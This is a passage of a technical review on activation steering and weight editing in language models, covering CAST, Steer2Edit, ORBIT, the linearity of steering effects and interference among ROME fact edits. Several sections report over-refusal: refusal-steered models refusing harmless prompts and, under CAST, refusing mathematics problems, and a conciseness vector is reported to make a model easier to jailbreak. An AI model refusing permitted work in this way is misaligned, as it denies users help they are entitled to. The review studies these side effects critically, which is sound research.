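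*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) gives more direct evidence that directions overlap. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a vector that makes answers more concise also made the model easier to jailbreak, although conciseness has little to do with refusal. A rank-one correction to such vectors reduced the harm while preserving the intended effect, and higher-rank corrections did not improve safety further. In general, replacing a vector v with v − (v · r) r removes its overlap with an unwanted unit vector r. The edit still applies to every input, but it no longer moves the hidden state along r.

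Even with a better gate or no overlap, an edit can still produce poor text on the target inputs. Xu and colleagues measured what they call utility from the combined probability of two matched answers, one expressing the concept and the other its opposite. For steering vectors, LoRA and fine-tuning of one layer, utility was highest when the edit strength was near zero and fell as the strength grew in either direction. They propose that large additions push the hidden state out of the region that later layers learned to process. The measure may overstate the damage, because utility also falls when probability shifts to a third, equally good answer.

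### Conditional steering

Steering a model to refuse harmful requests shows the cost of a constant gate clearly. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a refusal vector to a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then refused to name two countries that use the euro. Their method, conditional activation steering (CAST), adds the vector v only if the hidden state passes a test:

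$$\Delta h = \begin{cases} \alpha v & \text{if } \operatorname{sim}(h, \operatorname{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here c is the condition vector, proj_c h is the part of h along c, and sim is the cosine similarity. In this basic form, the similarity equals the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. Once a prompt passes the test, the method adds v at every later step of generation.

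Lee and colleagues compute the two vectors from different contrasts. For the refusal vector, they combine 100 harmless instructions with 100 pairs of openings, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me", and compare the hidden states at those openings. For the condition vector, they compare 4,050 harmful prompts from 45 categories with harmless ones, averaging over all the tokens. Each vector is the direction along which the centred examples vary most. A search then picks the layer, the threshold θ and whether the similarity must lie above or below θ. With the condition in place, the models still refused harmful prompts but answered most harmless ones.

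The gate is a classifier, and it can fail on inputs unlike the harmful prompts and everyday instructions used to build it. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that models with CAST scored zero on two sets of mathematics problems. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of these problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them. Because the gate is all-or-nothing, it applies the full vector to every input it wrongly classifies as harmful.

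The rival method in *AlphaSteer* uses the algebra of AlphaEdit instead of a threshold. It learns a matrix that turns hidden states into refusal vectors, restricted so that the hidden states of harmless prompts give vectors close to zero. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) scales the vector by a number computed for each token, and reports a better balance of safety and accuracy than AlphaSteer on three models. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a variant that rotates the hidden state towards a feature instead of adding a vector, and does so only if the state already points partly in that direction.

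A clean test of any such gate would keep everything else the same. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of editing activations, does this by using the same refusal vector and strength for plain steering and CAST.

### Steer2Edit: a gate derived from the weights

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, turn a steering vector into many small weight edits, each with its own gate. They edit individual neurons and attention heads, the units into which attention divides its work. Let W_i be the matrix through which component i writes into the hidden state, and let h_i be that component's input. For a neuron, W_i is its column of the down-projection and h_i is its activation. The steering vector v_i is the mean difference between the outputs of that layer's attention or feed-forward part with and without the behaviour. Each component receives a rank-one edit

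$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\, u_i k_i^{\top}$$

and a derivation in three steps determines u_i, k_i and λ_i.

**Output direction.** The edit should change the component's output only along v_i, so λ_i (z · u_i)(k_i · h_i) must be zero on every input for any vector z perpendicular to v_i. Since k_i · h_i is not always zero, z · u_i must be zero, so u_i must be parallel to v_i. Sun and colleagues set u_i = v_i/‖v_i‖.

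The input direction k_i should make the edit act on the inputs where the component already affects the behaviour. The score s_i = v_i · W_i h_i measures that effect, and k_i is chosen so that k_i · h_i correlates as strongly as possible with s_i across inputs. The solution is k_i = W_iᵀv_i, scaled to length one. Before scaling, k_i · h_i equals s_i, so the correlation is perfect. The edit therefore amplifies or reduces the part of the component's output that lies along v_i and leaves the rest unchanged. For a neuron, k_i is a single number, so there is no real choice to make, and the gate is proportional to the neuron's activation.

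**Magnitude.** With μ_i as the component's average input, the cosine ω_i between v_i and W_i μ_i shows whether the component usually promotes the behaviour or opposes it. Sun and colleagues choose the magnitudes that maximise

$$\sum_i \omega_i \lambda_i - \rho \sum_i \left( \alpha |\lambda_i| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2} \lambda_i^2 \right)$$

where ρ penalises large edits and α controls how many components the method leaves unedited. Setting the derivative to zero separately for positive and negative λ_i gives

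$$\lambda_i = \operatorname{sign}(\omega_i)\, \frac{\max(|\omega_i| - \rho\alpha,\ 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}$$

With ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, a component with ω_i = 0.3 gets λ_i = 0.5, one with −0.3 gets −0.5, and one with 0.1 gets no edit.

Sun and colleagues report that, at matched accuracy on unrelated tasks, the method beat the best of three steering baselines by 17.2 percent on safety, 9.8 percent on truthfulness and 12.2 percent on shortening the model's reasoning. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they also compared it with ITI, which selects attention heads and adds a fixed vector at each, and AUSteer, which selects units and multiplies their activations. Each table cell gives the percentage of jailbreak prompts refused and the average accuracy on mathematics, coding and common-sense questions.

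| Method | Balanced setting | Safest setting |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 49.9 / 35.5 | – |
| ITI | 70.5 / 27.2 | 81.8 / 9.0 |
| AUSteer | 77.2 / 30.2 | 87.5 / 16.0 |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2 / 28.0 | – |

Scaling did better than fixed addition on both measures at both settings, as expected from the gates. But the methods edited different components, so the gate may not be the only reason.

A more specific locality test uses harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The unedited model already refused 60.1 percent of them. After editing with Steer2Edit, the model refused 66.4 percent of them and 88.1 percent of jailbreaks. With constant steering, it refused about as many harmless prompts (65.8 percent) but only 60.5 percent of jailbreaks.

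To test the gate, Sun and colleagues replaced k_i with the component's average input, which makes the edit apply more evenly across inputs. The table compares the two versions. For the first four models, the target is refusal or truthfulness in percent, and for the last two it is the number of reasoning tokens (lower is better).

| Model | Target, selective gate | Target, average gate | Accuracy, selective gate | Accuracy, average gate |
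|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 88.2 | 87.9 | 28.0 | 21.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.2 | 77.5 | 40.2 | 34.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.0 | 55.8 | 44.4 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.1 | 50.4 | 62.7 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3,467 | 3,266 | 79.0 | 51.1 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-7B | 4,445 | 5,216 | 72.1 | 66.7 |

The selective gate preserved more accuracy in five of the six models, and the results on the target were mostly similar. Part of the difference may come from gate strength, because using the average input as the key gives the largest average gate of any key of the same length.

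Sun and colleagues also adapted AlphaEdit to refusal. It left accuracy almost unchanged, at 35.0 percent, but raised refusals only from 49.9 to 50.3 percent. They conclude that AlphaEdit's constraint is too restrictive for changing behaviour. However, they applied AlphaEdit to one feed-forward layer and Steer2Edit to components throughout the network, so the constraint may not explain the small increase.

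### What averages can hide

An average over several benchmarks can hide severe damage to one ability. In Llama-2-70B-Chat, Steer2Edit raised refusals of jailbreaks from 66.6 to 97.0 percent and lowered average accuracy from 51.8 to 35.7 percent. Constant steering at a strength of 1.5 left a similar average, 37.9 percent, but did its damage elsewhere:

| Benchmark | No edit | Constant steering | Steer2Edit |
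|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 64.3 | 46.3 | 44.8 |
| Mathematics | 48.3 | 37.6 | 26.9 |
| Coding | 42.7 | 29.8 | 35.5 |

Steer2Edit reduced this model's accuracy in mathematics by almost half. An edit can therefore harm unrelated tasks even when a selective gate improves the overall trade-off.

Scores based on probabilities can also look normal when the model's text is poor. Suresh and Hariharan matched AlphaEdit's published scores on new facts and similar subjects, but their edited models produced incoherent text, whereas Fang and colleagues had reported fluent text. Part of the problem was a fault in the shared code for generating text. Replacing that code seemed to fix the unedited models' output, but the edited models' output remained incoherent. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the cause was another fault in the code or damage from the edits.

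## How effects scale and add up: linearity

Under the additive formula, Δh changes by a constant amount for each unit of edit strength. The output changes in proportion to Δh only while Δh is small, because the later layers are nonlinear.

### Small edits and large ones

Let F(h) be the log-odds of Rome over Paris as a function of the hidden state at the edited layer, with all later layers included. Adding m units of a direction d gives

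$$F(h + m d) = F(h) + m\,\nabla F(h) \cdot d + \frac{m^2}{2}\, d^{\top} H d + \dots$$

The gradient ∇F(h) contains the rate at which the log-odds change with each entry of h, and the matrix H contains the rates at which those rates change. The response is close to a straight line when the m² term is much smaller than the m term. Suppose the two terms are 2m and −0.1m², and the rest is negligible. Doubling m from 1 to 2 then nearly doubles the effect, from 1.9 to 3.6, but doubling m from 5 to 10 only raises it from 7.5 to 10.

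The slope ∇F(h) · d depends on h, so it differs between prompts. A vector can have a nearly linear effect on every prompt and still have the opposite of the intended effect on some of them, as Tan and colleagues found when they fitted a line to each question. When the effect is linear, knowing the slope on one prompt lets us predict the edit's effect on that prompt, but not on others.

Normalisation sets a limit on large edits. In its simplest form, it divides the hidden state by its length, so

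$$\gamma(h + m v) = \frac{h + m v}{\lVert h + m v \rVert} \;\to\; \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} \quad \text{as } m \to \infty$$

and tends to −v/‖v‖ as m goes to minus infinity. The table shows the approach to this limit when h has length 10 and v has length 1 and is at right angles to h.

| Strength m | Component along v after normalising | Component along the original h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
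| 5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The first 5 units of strength raise the component along v by 0.45, while the last 50 raise it by less than 0.02. Meanwhile, the original content of the hidden state, including whatever the model had computed about the prompt, shrinks towards zero.

The same limit applies when the edit comes many layers before the output. Each later attention or feed-forward part takes a normalised copy of the hidden state as input, so its output stays bounded however large m becomes. The final state is then mv plus a bounded vector. For large m, this normalises to the direction of v, and the prediction is the same for every prompt.

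### Preference and utility

Xu and colleagues measured how the output responds to edit strength in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using steering vectors, LoRA adapters and fine-tuned down-projections. If P₊ is the probability of an answer that expresses a concept and P₋ that of its matched opposite, then

$$\text{preference} = \log \frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log \frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}$$

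Suppose an edit changes the probabilities of the two answers from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.09 and 0.01. Preference rises from 1.1 to 2.2 because the first answer is now nine times as likely as the second, up from three times. Utility falls from −0.4 to −2.2 because the combined probability of the two answers drops from 0.4 to 0.1, with the rest moving to other text.

The preference curves were typically close to straight around zero strength, then bent, and flattened out at large strengths in either direction. Utility peaked at or near zero strength, fell on both sides, and then levelled off. In some cases, a slight push in one direction raised utility.

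Xu and colleagues model the region that later layers can process as an activation manifold, a low-dimensional surface near which the hidden states of ordinary text lie. They represent the loss of reliability away from this surface by a factor between 0 and 1, which for positive strengths is

$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_+)^2}{L_+}\right)^{-p_+}$$

Here m₊ is the strength at which the edited state supposedly meets the surface, L₊ controls how far it can move before the factor drops, and p₊ controls how steeply the factor then falls. Negative strengths have their own three parameters. The curves for preference and utility are

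$$\text{preference} = (\alpha m + \beta)\, D(m) + b, \qquad \text{utility} = \beta_u D(m) + b_u$$

The fits were close. R², the share of the variation in the measurements that a curve accounts for, was at least 0.95 for 36 of the 42 preference curves and at least 0.96 for all 42 utility curves. But a preference curve has nine adjustable parameters, and the measured shapes are smooth, so a good fit is weak evidence for any one explanation. Xu and colleagues also inferred m₊ and the other parameters from the same curves the theory is supposed to explain, and did not measure a hidden state's distance from the surface.

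Normalisation leads to the same formula without a manifold. Suppose the model reads preference from the normalised state as a dot product with a direction w, and v has length one. Then

$$w \cdot \gamma(h + m v) = \frac{w \cdot h + m\,(w \cdot v)}{\sqrt{L + (m - m_0)^2}}, \qquad m_0 = -h \cdot v, \quad L = \lVert h \rVert^2 - (h \cdot v)^2$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is Xu and colleagues' preference curve with p₊ = ½ and b = 0. Setting w · v = 0 gives their utility curve. A network with one normalisation step and a linear readout would therefore fit their theory perfectly, whether or not its hidden states lay near any surface.

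An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding vectors of equal length at right angles to the hidden state, some pointing towards states that occur in ordinary text and others pointing away from them. Normalisation would shrink the original content equally in both cases, so if only the vectors pointing away damaged utility, that would be evidence for the manifold explanation.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a curve fitted to the training questions predicted the response on new ones. For steering vectors, R² was at least 0.65 for 17 of 18 preference curves. For LoRA and fine-tuning, it was negative for 8 of 24, with a low of −12, meaning that those curves predicted worse than a flat line at the average. When they refitted the formula to the new questions, it again fit closely in most cases, so the curve's shape carried over better than its fitted parameters did.

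A likely reason is that a weight edit's gate depends on the input, so the edit's response should vary more across sets of questions than a steering vector's does. However, seven of the eight failures were on AxBench, which had the smallest test set.

### Steering and examples in the prompt

People can also change a model's behaviour by putting examples of what they want in the prompt. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of examples and steering add up. In their main experiments, they asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say statements typical of a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They used five personas with 1,000 statements each, and the answer matching the persona was "Yes" for half of the statements. They included up to 128 earlier questions with answers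 that matched the persona in the prompt, and used a difference-of-means vector to steer the model towards or away from the persona.

Let p be the probability of an answer that matches the persona, m the steering coefficient and N the number of examples. In simplified notation, their model is

$$\log \frac{p}{1 - p} = a m + b + \kappa N^{q}$$

The constant b is the model's starting tendency, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and κ and q describe the effect of the examples. Since q is less than 1, each further example adds less than the one before. The persona becomes the more likely answer when the right-hand side passes zero, which happens at

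$$N^* = \left( -\frac{a m + b}{\kappa} \right)^{1/q}$$

With b = −4, a = 2, κ = 0.5 and q = 0.5, the crossover takes 64 examples without steering, 16 with m = 1 and 144 with m = −1. With 16 examples in the prompt, increasing m from 0 to 1 to 2 raises the probability of the persona's answer from 12 to 50 to 88 percent. Each step adds the same 2 units of log-odds, although the change in probability looks abrupt.

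To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to data that left out some steering strengths, then used it to predict the results at those strengths. The predicted probabilities correlated with the measured ones at r = 0.98. For the crossover points, the correlation was 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The correlation for the probabilities was also 0.98 in the larger Llama-3.1-70B, though this model needed far fewer examples to adopt a persona.

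These correlations are between averages, with each measured point averaged over 100 random sequences of examples. Bigelow and colleagues say that the formula fits such averages better than it fits the raw data. It can therefore predict the average number of examples needed to produce a persona, but not how the model will answer a particular question. The correlation would also be just as high if every prediction were too large by the same factor.

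In their Bayesian interpretation of the formula, steering changes the model's prior belief in a persona (its belief before it has any evidence), and the examples supply the evidence. The sum alone cannot establish this, because adding 2 to the log-odds of the prior has the same effect as adding one fixed piece of evidence worth 2. The results are stronger evidence that the effects add up than they are for this interpretation of each term.

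The effects add only over a limited range. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the model to strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. At much larger strengths, the probability of matching the persona approached 50 percent, even with many examples in the prompt.

The normalisation limit would produce this result. If a huge vector makes the model give the same answer to every question, that answer matches the persona on half the statements, because half call for "Yes" and half for "No". The examples stop mattering because their contribution to the final state is negligible compared with the vector's.

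### Combining steering vectors

Two vectors added at the same layer give Δh = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ exactly. The output, however, gains a term that neither vector produces alone. To second order, the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by

$$m_1 m_2\, v_1^{\top} H v_2$$

Doubling both strengths doubles the linear effects but quadruples this interaction, so a combination that works at low strength can fail at high strength.

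Normalisation is one source of interaction, because each extra vector weakens the others even when none of them overlap. Suppose the hidden state and each added vector have length 10, and all are at right angles to one another. After normalising to length 1, the component along each added vector is 0.71 with one vector, 0.58 with two and 0.45 with four.

Overlapping directions cause a different problem, which would arise even in a perfectly linear model. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) compared steering vectors for conversational tones at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. The vectors for a concise and an expert tone had a cosine of −0.45, and those for a casual and an empathetic tone had a cosine of 0.46. If both vectors in a pair have length one, adding them shifts the hidden state by 0.55 along each direction in the first pair and by 1.46 in the second.

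A user who knows the cosines can correct for this. Multiplying the concise and expert vectors by 1/0.55, or about 1.8, restores a full unit along each. It also lengthens the total vector, which brings the edit closer to saturation. Vectors also differ in length, so the longest can dominate the sum. For personality traits in the same model, the longest vector was 2.8 times the length of the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times at layer 14. The trait with the longest vector also varied by layer.

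Another common remedy is to make the second vector orthogonal to the first by subtracting its component along the first. This protects only the first concept. With the concise vector first and the expert vector second, the shift along the concise vector becomes 1, but the shift along the expert vector is −0.45 + (1 − 0.45²), or about 0.35, which is less than the 0.55 from simply adding them. The result also depends on which vector comes first.

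Subbiah and colleagues compared four ways of combining two writing styles, after tuning the layer and coefficient of each style's vector separately:

- **Orthogonalised:** remove the overlap from the second vector and add both.
- **Different layers:** add each vector at its own layer.
- **Tuned mean:** average the two vectors after multiplying each by its coefficient.
- **Unit norm:** scale both vectors to length one, average them and multiply by a shared coefficient.

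The table shows how much the strength of each style in the text changed on average, compared with steering for that style alone. It also shows the text's coherence. Style strength and coherence are both scored from 0 to 100.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, change in style | Qwen2.5-7B, coherence | Llama-3.1-8B, change in style | Llama-3.1-8B, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
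| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method weakened both styles on average. Some of this loss is consistent with linearity, because taking a mean halves each vector and would weaken each style even in a perfectly linear model. The first two methods test linearity better because they add the vectors without halving them. They still lost 16 to 29 points, and the text was often incoherent, as one would expect if two strong edits together exceeded the linear range.

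Subbiah and colleagues then combined up to four vectors on email and summary tasks. With four, most methods no longer produced the styles at all. The unit-norm method kept the text coherent, and coherence rose as they added vectors. They suggest that the unit-norm method's shared coefficient should grow with the number of styles. That would make sense, since averaging four vectors with a fixed coefficient gives each one half the strength it has in a pair.

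### Rotating the hidden state

ORBIT, the method that Ghasemi and colleagues propose, replaces the sum of vectors with a single rotation. It first builds a subspace containing the directions of all the wanted attributes and splits the hidden state into a part inside the subspace, h_in, and a part outside it, which it leaves alone. For each attribute with direction b_k, it computes a gate that opens only if the hidden state points away from the attribute. The gates determine a target direction t, and the method turns h_in to point along t without changing its length:

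$$g_k = \max(0,\ -h \cdot b_k), \qquad t = \frac{\sum_k g_k b_k}{\left\lVert \sum_k g_k b_k \right\rVert}, \qquad h_{\text{in}}' = \lVert h_{\text{in}} \rVert\, t$$

In a simplified case with two perpendicular attributes, suppose h_in is (−3, −4). The gates are 3 and 4, so t is (0.6, 0.8) and the new state is (3, 4). Both attributes have changed sign, and the length is still 5. The rotation has no adjustable strength, so it does not allow the proportional control that a coefficient offers. An optional step after the rotation, the boost, adds a vector whose strength needs tuning.

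Ghasemi and colleagues tested ORBIT with the boost on five conversational tones and five personality traits, alone and in every combination of two or three. A language model rated each attribute from 0 to 10. The table gives the average gain over the unsteered model for one, two and three attributes at once.

| Model | Attributes | Sum of vectors | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Tones | 1.95 / 0.66 / 0.27 | 2.31 / 0.88 / 0.57 |
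| | Traits | 1.26 / 0.74 / 0.41 | 2.56 / 2.27 / 1.83 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Tones | 2.78 / 0.93 / 0.41 | 2.93 / 1.37 / 0.38 |
| | Traits | 1.60 / 0.03 / 0.05 | 2.19 / 1.78 / 1.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tones | 1.94 / 0.69 / 0.58 | 2.28 / 1.11 / 0.49 |
| | Traits | 0.80 / 0.58 / 0.35 | 1.51 / 1.67 / 1.97 |

The gain per attribute from summed vectors fell sharply from one attribute to three in every row. ORBIT did much better on traits. Its advantage on tones was small, and with three tones it fell slightly behind the sum in two of the three models. An average can rise even when one attribute gets worse, so Ghasemi and colleagues used a second score that is positive only if every attribute improves. With three tones, this score was negative for the sum in all three models and positive for ORBIT, though only 0.02 in Llama-3.2-3B.

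The methods differ in more than rotation. ORBIT acts twice in every layer, and its gate depends on the token. The summed vector has a constant gate, and Ghasemi and colleagues note that such additions usually work only at a few layers. Rotation without the boost kept text coherent but had a limited effect when the hidden state had only a small component in the subspace. The experiments therefore show that ORBIT as a whole combines traits better than a sum does, but not how much of the improvement comes from rotation.

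### Edits at different layers

An edit at one layer changes the inputs of every layer above it, including the inputs that determine the gates of other edits. Suppose one edit doubles the output of a ReLU neuron at layer 10 whose input on some prompt is −0.5. The neuron is off, so this edit alone does nothing. A second edit, at layer 5, raises the neuron's input by 1, to 0.5, and alone makes the neuron output 0.5. With both edits, the neuron outputs 1. The separate effects add up to only 0.5, so half of the joint effect comes from the interaction.

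A steering vector's gate is constant, so another edit cannot change it. But the layers between two steering vectors still respond to the first, and may amplify it in a direction that the second also affects. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that this amplification is why vectors at different layers often produced incoherent text. MEMIT, which spreads weight edits over several layers, handles the problem by recomputing the activations after it edits each layer.

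### Why errors accumulate over many fact edits

When ROME makes many edits one after another, all of them change the same matrix. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what this does to facts that nobody meant to change. Let k_i and v_i be the key and value of edit i, and W_i the matrix after that edit. Adding up n edits gives, for any other fact with key k_j,

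$$(W_n - W_0)\,k_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i, k_j)\,(v_i - W_{i-1}k_i), \qquad p(k_i, k_j) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_i) \cdot k_j}{(C^{-1}k_i) \cdot k_i}$$

The coefficient p is ROME's gate for edit i, evaluated on the other fact's key. Each edit therefore adds its own direction to the other fact's value, scaled by the overlap between the keys. The same formula applies to a fact that was itself edited, except that the sum includes only later edits, so the first edits in a series get the most interference and the last one gets none.

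There is no interference if p is zero for every pair, which requires the keys to be at right angles after whitening, a transformation that makes the neurons' activations uncorrelated and equally large on average. But a layer with 16,384 neurons can have at most 16,384 such keys. If a model stores more facts than that in one layer, some of their keys must overlap, as features do in superposition.

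Hu and colleagues computed p for every pair among 128 facts in 11 models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-2-13B. In every layer of every model, most values were close to zero, but some were large. They conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason long series of edits fail.

In the first layer of GPT-J, Hu and colleagues reported a p of 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and also for Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1. GPT-J's first feed-forward layer runs alongside attention rather than after it, so its key depends only on the current token. Both surnames end in "ovsky" and both version numbers end in ".1", so each pair probably shares its last token and therefore its key. This explanation is simpler than that of Hu and colleagues, who attribute such overlaps to related knowledge. After the pairs with a value of 1.00, the next highest value in that layer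 was 0.13. ROME normally edits GPT-J at a later layer, where the key also reflects earlier words.

They also report that overlap decreases as models grow, but they measure it by kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are relative to its spread. Multiplying every p by ten would make the interference ten times larger without changing the kurtosis. Their plots give more direct evidence, showing fewer visible overlaps in the first layer of larger models.

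Interference grows faster when the errors from different edits point the same way. For a layer of 16,384 neurons, the typical size of ROME's gate on ordinary text is roughly 1/128. If every edit adds a vector of length one, the errors from n edits have a total length of about √n/128 when they point in random directions, because they partly cancel, and about n/128 when they all point the same way. Hu and colleagues describe linear growth, which matches errors that point the same way.

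| Successive edits | Interference, random directions | Interference, same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 7.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 | 78 |

ROME began to degrade after only 32 edits in the MEMIT experiments. On this estimate, typical overlaps would by then have shifted an unrelated fact by at most a quarter of the length of one edit, so something else probably contributed. Two possible causes are larger overlaps between related subjects and compounding between edits. The formula contains v_i − W_{i−1}k_i, the gap between the edit's target value and the value the current matrix gives. This gap can widen as earlier edits distort the matrix, making later edits larger and increasing the interference they cause.

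Hu and colleagues confirmed in GPT-J that repeated ROME edits steadily lowered the model's confidence in unrelated facts until it forgot them. They did not test whether the facts with the largest overlaps were forgotten first, which would have tied the failures more closely to superposition.

Later editing methods have raised the limit from dozens of edits to thousands, mostly by reducing how strongly other facts trigger each edit. AlphaEdit and SCAN both preserved general abilities through 3,000 successive edits, though AlphaEdit's CounterFact scores were close to chance by 5,000. The limit is lower for closely related facts, which AlphaEdit had already damaged in Llama-3-8B by 2,000 edits.

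## How far a concept edit spreads

Long series of fact edits fail because the edits spread to facts that should stay the same. A concept edit can also fail by spreading too little, for example by raising the probability of "anger" but not of "fury" or "resentment". Even if an edit raises the probability of all three words, the new emotion may not affect how the model works out what comes next.

### Four edits to six emotions

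Han and colleagues compared neuron scaling, fine-tuning, SAE features and steering vectors as ways to edit the concepts of happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, disgust and fear. They had 400 sentences for each emotion, half from an existing dataset and half written by GPT-4. They used a quarter of the sentences to find the neurons, features and vectors, a quarter to choose the edit strengths, and half to test the edits. Fine-tuning needed more data, so they expanded its dataset to 1,200 examples per emotion.

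For neuron scaling, they selected 400 to 500 neurons using the attribution scores of Dai and colleagues, with the emotion's name as the answer. To find an SAE feature, they ranked features by a similar score, set each of the top ten to a very large value and checked which word the model repeated. With the anger feature set to 100, for example, the model repeatedly wrote "anger". The right feature was among the top ten for about 80 percent of sentences.

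GPT-4 rated the edited and unedited texts in both orders, and human reviewers agreed with it in 92 percent of the 800 cases they checked. The table gives the percentage of test sentences on which the edit raised the rating, averaged over the emotions.

| Model | Layer | Neurons | Fine-tuning | SAE feature | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 30 (deep) | 46.6 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 61.7 |
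| | 20 (middle) | 34.5 | 25.6 | 97.5 | 82.8 |
| | 5 (shallow) | 37.9 | 38.9 | none found | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24 (deep) | 48.3 | 26.6 | 95.6 | 47.3 |
| | 15 (middle) | 45.3 | 26.1 | none found | 98.5 |
| | 5 (shallow) | 45.8 | 33.5 | none found | 100 |

Han and colleagues conclude that SAE features are the most reliable of the four, which is true at the three layers where they found a feature. But steering succeeded every time at layer 5 in both models, so a user who can choose the layer would do at least as well with a steering vector. The ranking also varies by emotion. At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, steering raised happiness in 84 percent of cases and the SAE feature in 65 percent.

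The way they chose features probably helped too. A feature that makes the model repeat "anger" has already been tested for its effect on the output, much as Arad and colleagues test features with their output score. The steering vectors had no such test, except when their strength was chosen.

The neuron and fine-tuning edits may have worked no better than random ones. An edit that disturbed the text at random would raise the rating about as often as it lowered it, and would succeed in just under half of cases because ties count as failures. None of the averages for these two methods is above 50 percent. The edits could still have had a real effect if they often left the rating unchanged, but we can't tell from the success rate alone. Han and colleagues suggest that their simple dataset may partly explain why fine-tuning did badly.

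One example begins with the discovery of an old family photo album. The original Llama-3-8B and the model with scaled anger neurons both continued with excitement and curiosity. With the SAE feature, the model wrote that the person felt angry that their parents had never shown them the album. The steered text mentioned "a strong emotion" and then began repeating phrases about the tone of remembered words.

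### The word "anger" and the concept of anger

To see how far each edit spread, Han and colleagues strengthened anger after the favourite-breakfast prompt, which ends in "You feel". They measured the average probability of several groups of words over the next 20 tokens. The table shows the factor by which each probability rose or fell after the edit.

| Words | Neurons | SAE feature | Steering vector |
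|---|---|---|---|
| anger | × 7.3 | × 1,100 | × 9.2 |
| rage, irritation, fury, mad | × 1.8 | × 220 | × 8.8 |
| frustration, argument, resentment, yelling | × 1.0 | × 54 | × 20 |
| calmness, joy, contentment, happy | × 0.31 | × 0.41 | × 0.12 |
| banana, laptop, galaxy, violin | × 0.37 | × 0.37 | × 0.44 |

The neuron edit raised "anger" but barely affected its synonyms and left related words unchanged. The text lost the word "happy" but stayed cheerful. Han and colleagues infer that neuron editing finds a pattern of words, while an SAE feature captures the concept.

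The SAE feature's large numbers come partly from a stronger edit, which raised "anger" itself over a hundred times as much as the other methods did. A fairer measure of spread compares the rise in other words with the rise in "anger" on a logarithmic scale. By this measure, steering spread furthest, and only the neuron edit was narrow. Synonyms rose 30 percent as far as "anger" with neurons, 77 percent with the SAE feature and 98 percent with steering. Related words rose 0, 57 and 135 percent as far, respectively.

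The neuron search was for neurons that made the word "anger" more likely, so its narrow result is not surprising. But the search for SAE features started from the same word and gave a broader result, which supports part of Han and colleagues' conclusion.

Still, the evidence is thin. It comes from one prompt and one emotion, with four words in each group. Words such as "banana" became less than half as likely under every edit, so a change by a factor of two or three may mean little. Averaging over 20 tokens also mixes the edit's direct effect with the effect of the text the model has already written. Once the model has written that someone is frustrated, other angry words become more likely, even if the edit has no further effect.

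### Neuron overlap and general ability

Han and colleagues also used their conversion of hidden-state changes into neuron changes to compare the methods. They divided each neuron's change by its normal activation and selected the neurons with the highest ratios:

$$r_{\text{SAE}} = \frac{W_{\text{down}}^{+}\,(h_{\text{rec}} - h)}{n}, \qquad r_{\text{steer}} = \frac{W_{\text{down}}^{+}\,v}{n}$$

Here W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the down-projection, h_rec is the edited reconstruction and the division is entry by entry. At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the selections for SAE features and steering vectors overlapped by 66 percent. The overlap was 6 percent between neuron editing and fine-tuning, and less than 3 percent for every other pair. They take this as support for sorting the methods into two families, those that add directly to the hidden state and those that change the weights or neurons that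 write to it.

Both formulas divide by the same activations n, which could produce much of the overlap. A neuron with an activation of 0.001 needs a change of only 0.02 to reach a ratio of 20, while one with an activation of 1 needs a change of 20. Nearly inactive neurons therefore tend to rank near the top of both lists, whatever the edits are. Even if the two edits were unrelated, about 59 percent of the selected neurons would appear in both lists if the ranking ignored the sign of the ratio, and 29 percent if it used the sign. These figures assume that neuron changes follow a bell curve and that activations are spread smoothly around zero. Two random selections of 450 neurons from the layer's 14,336 would overlap by only 3 percent.

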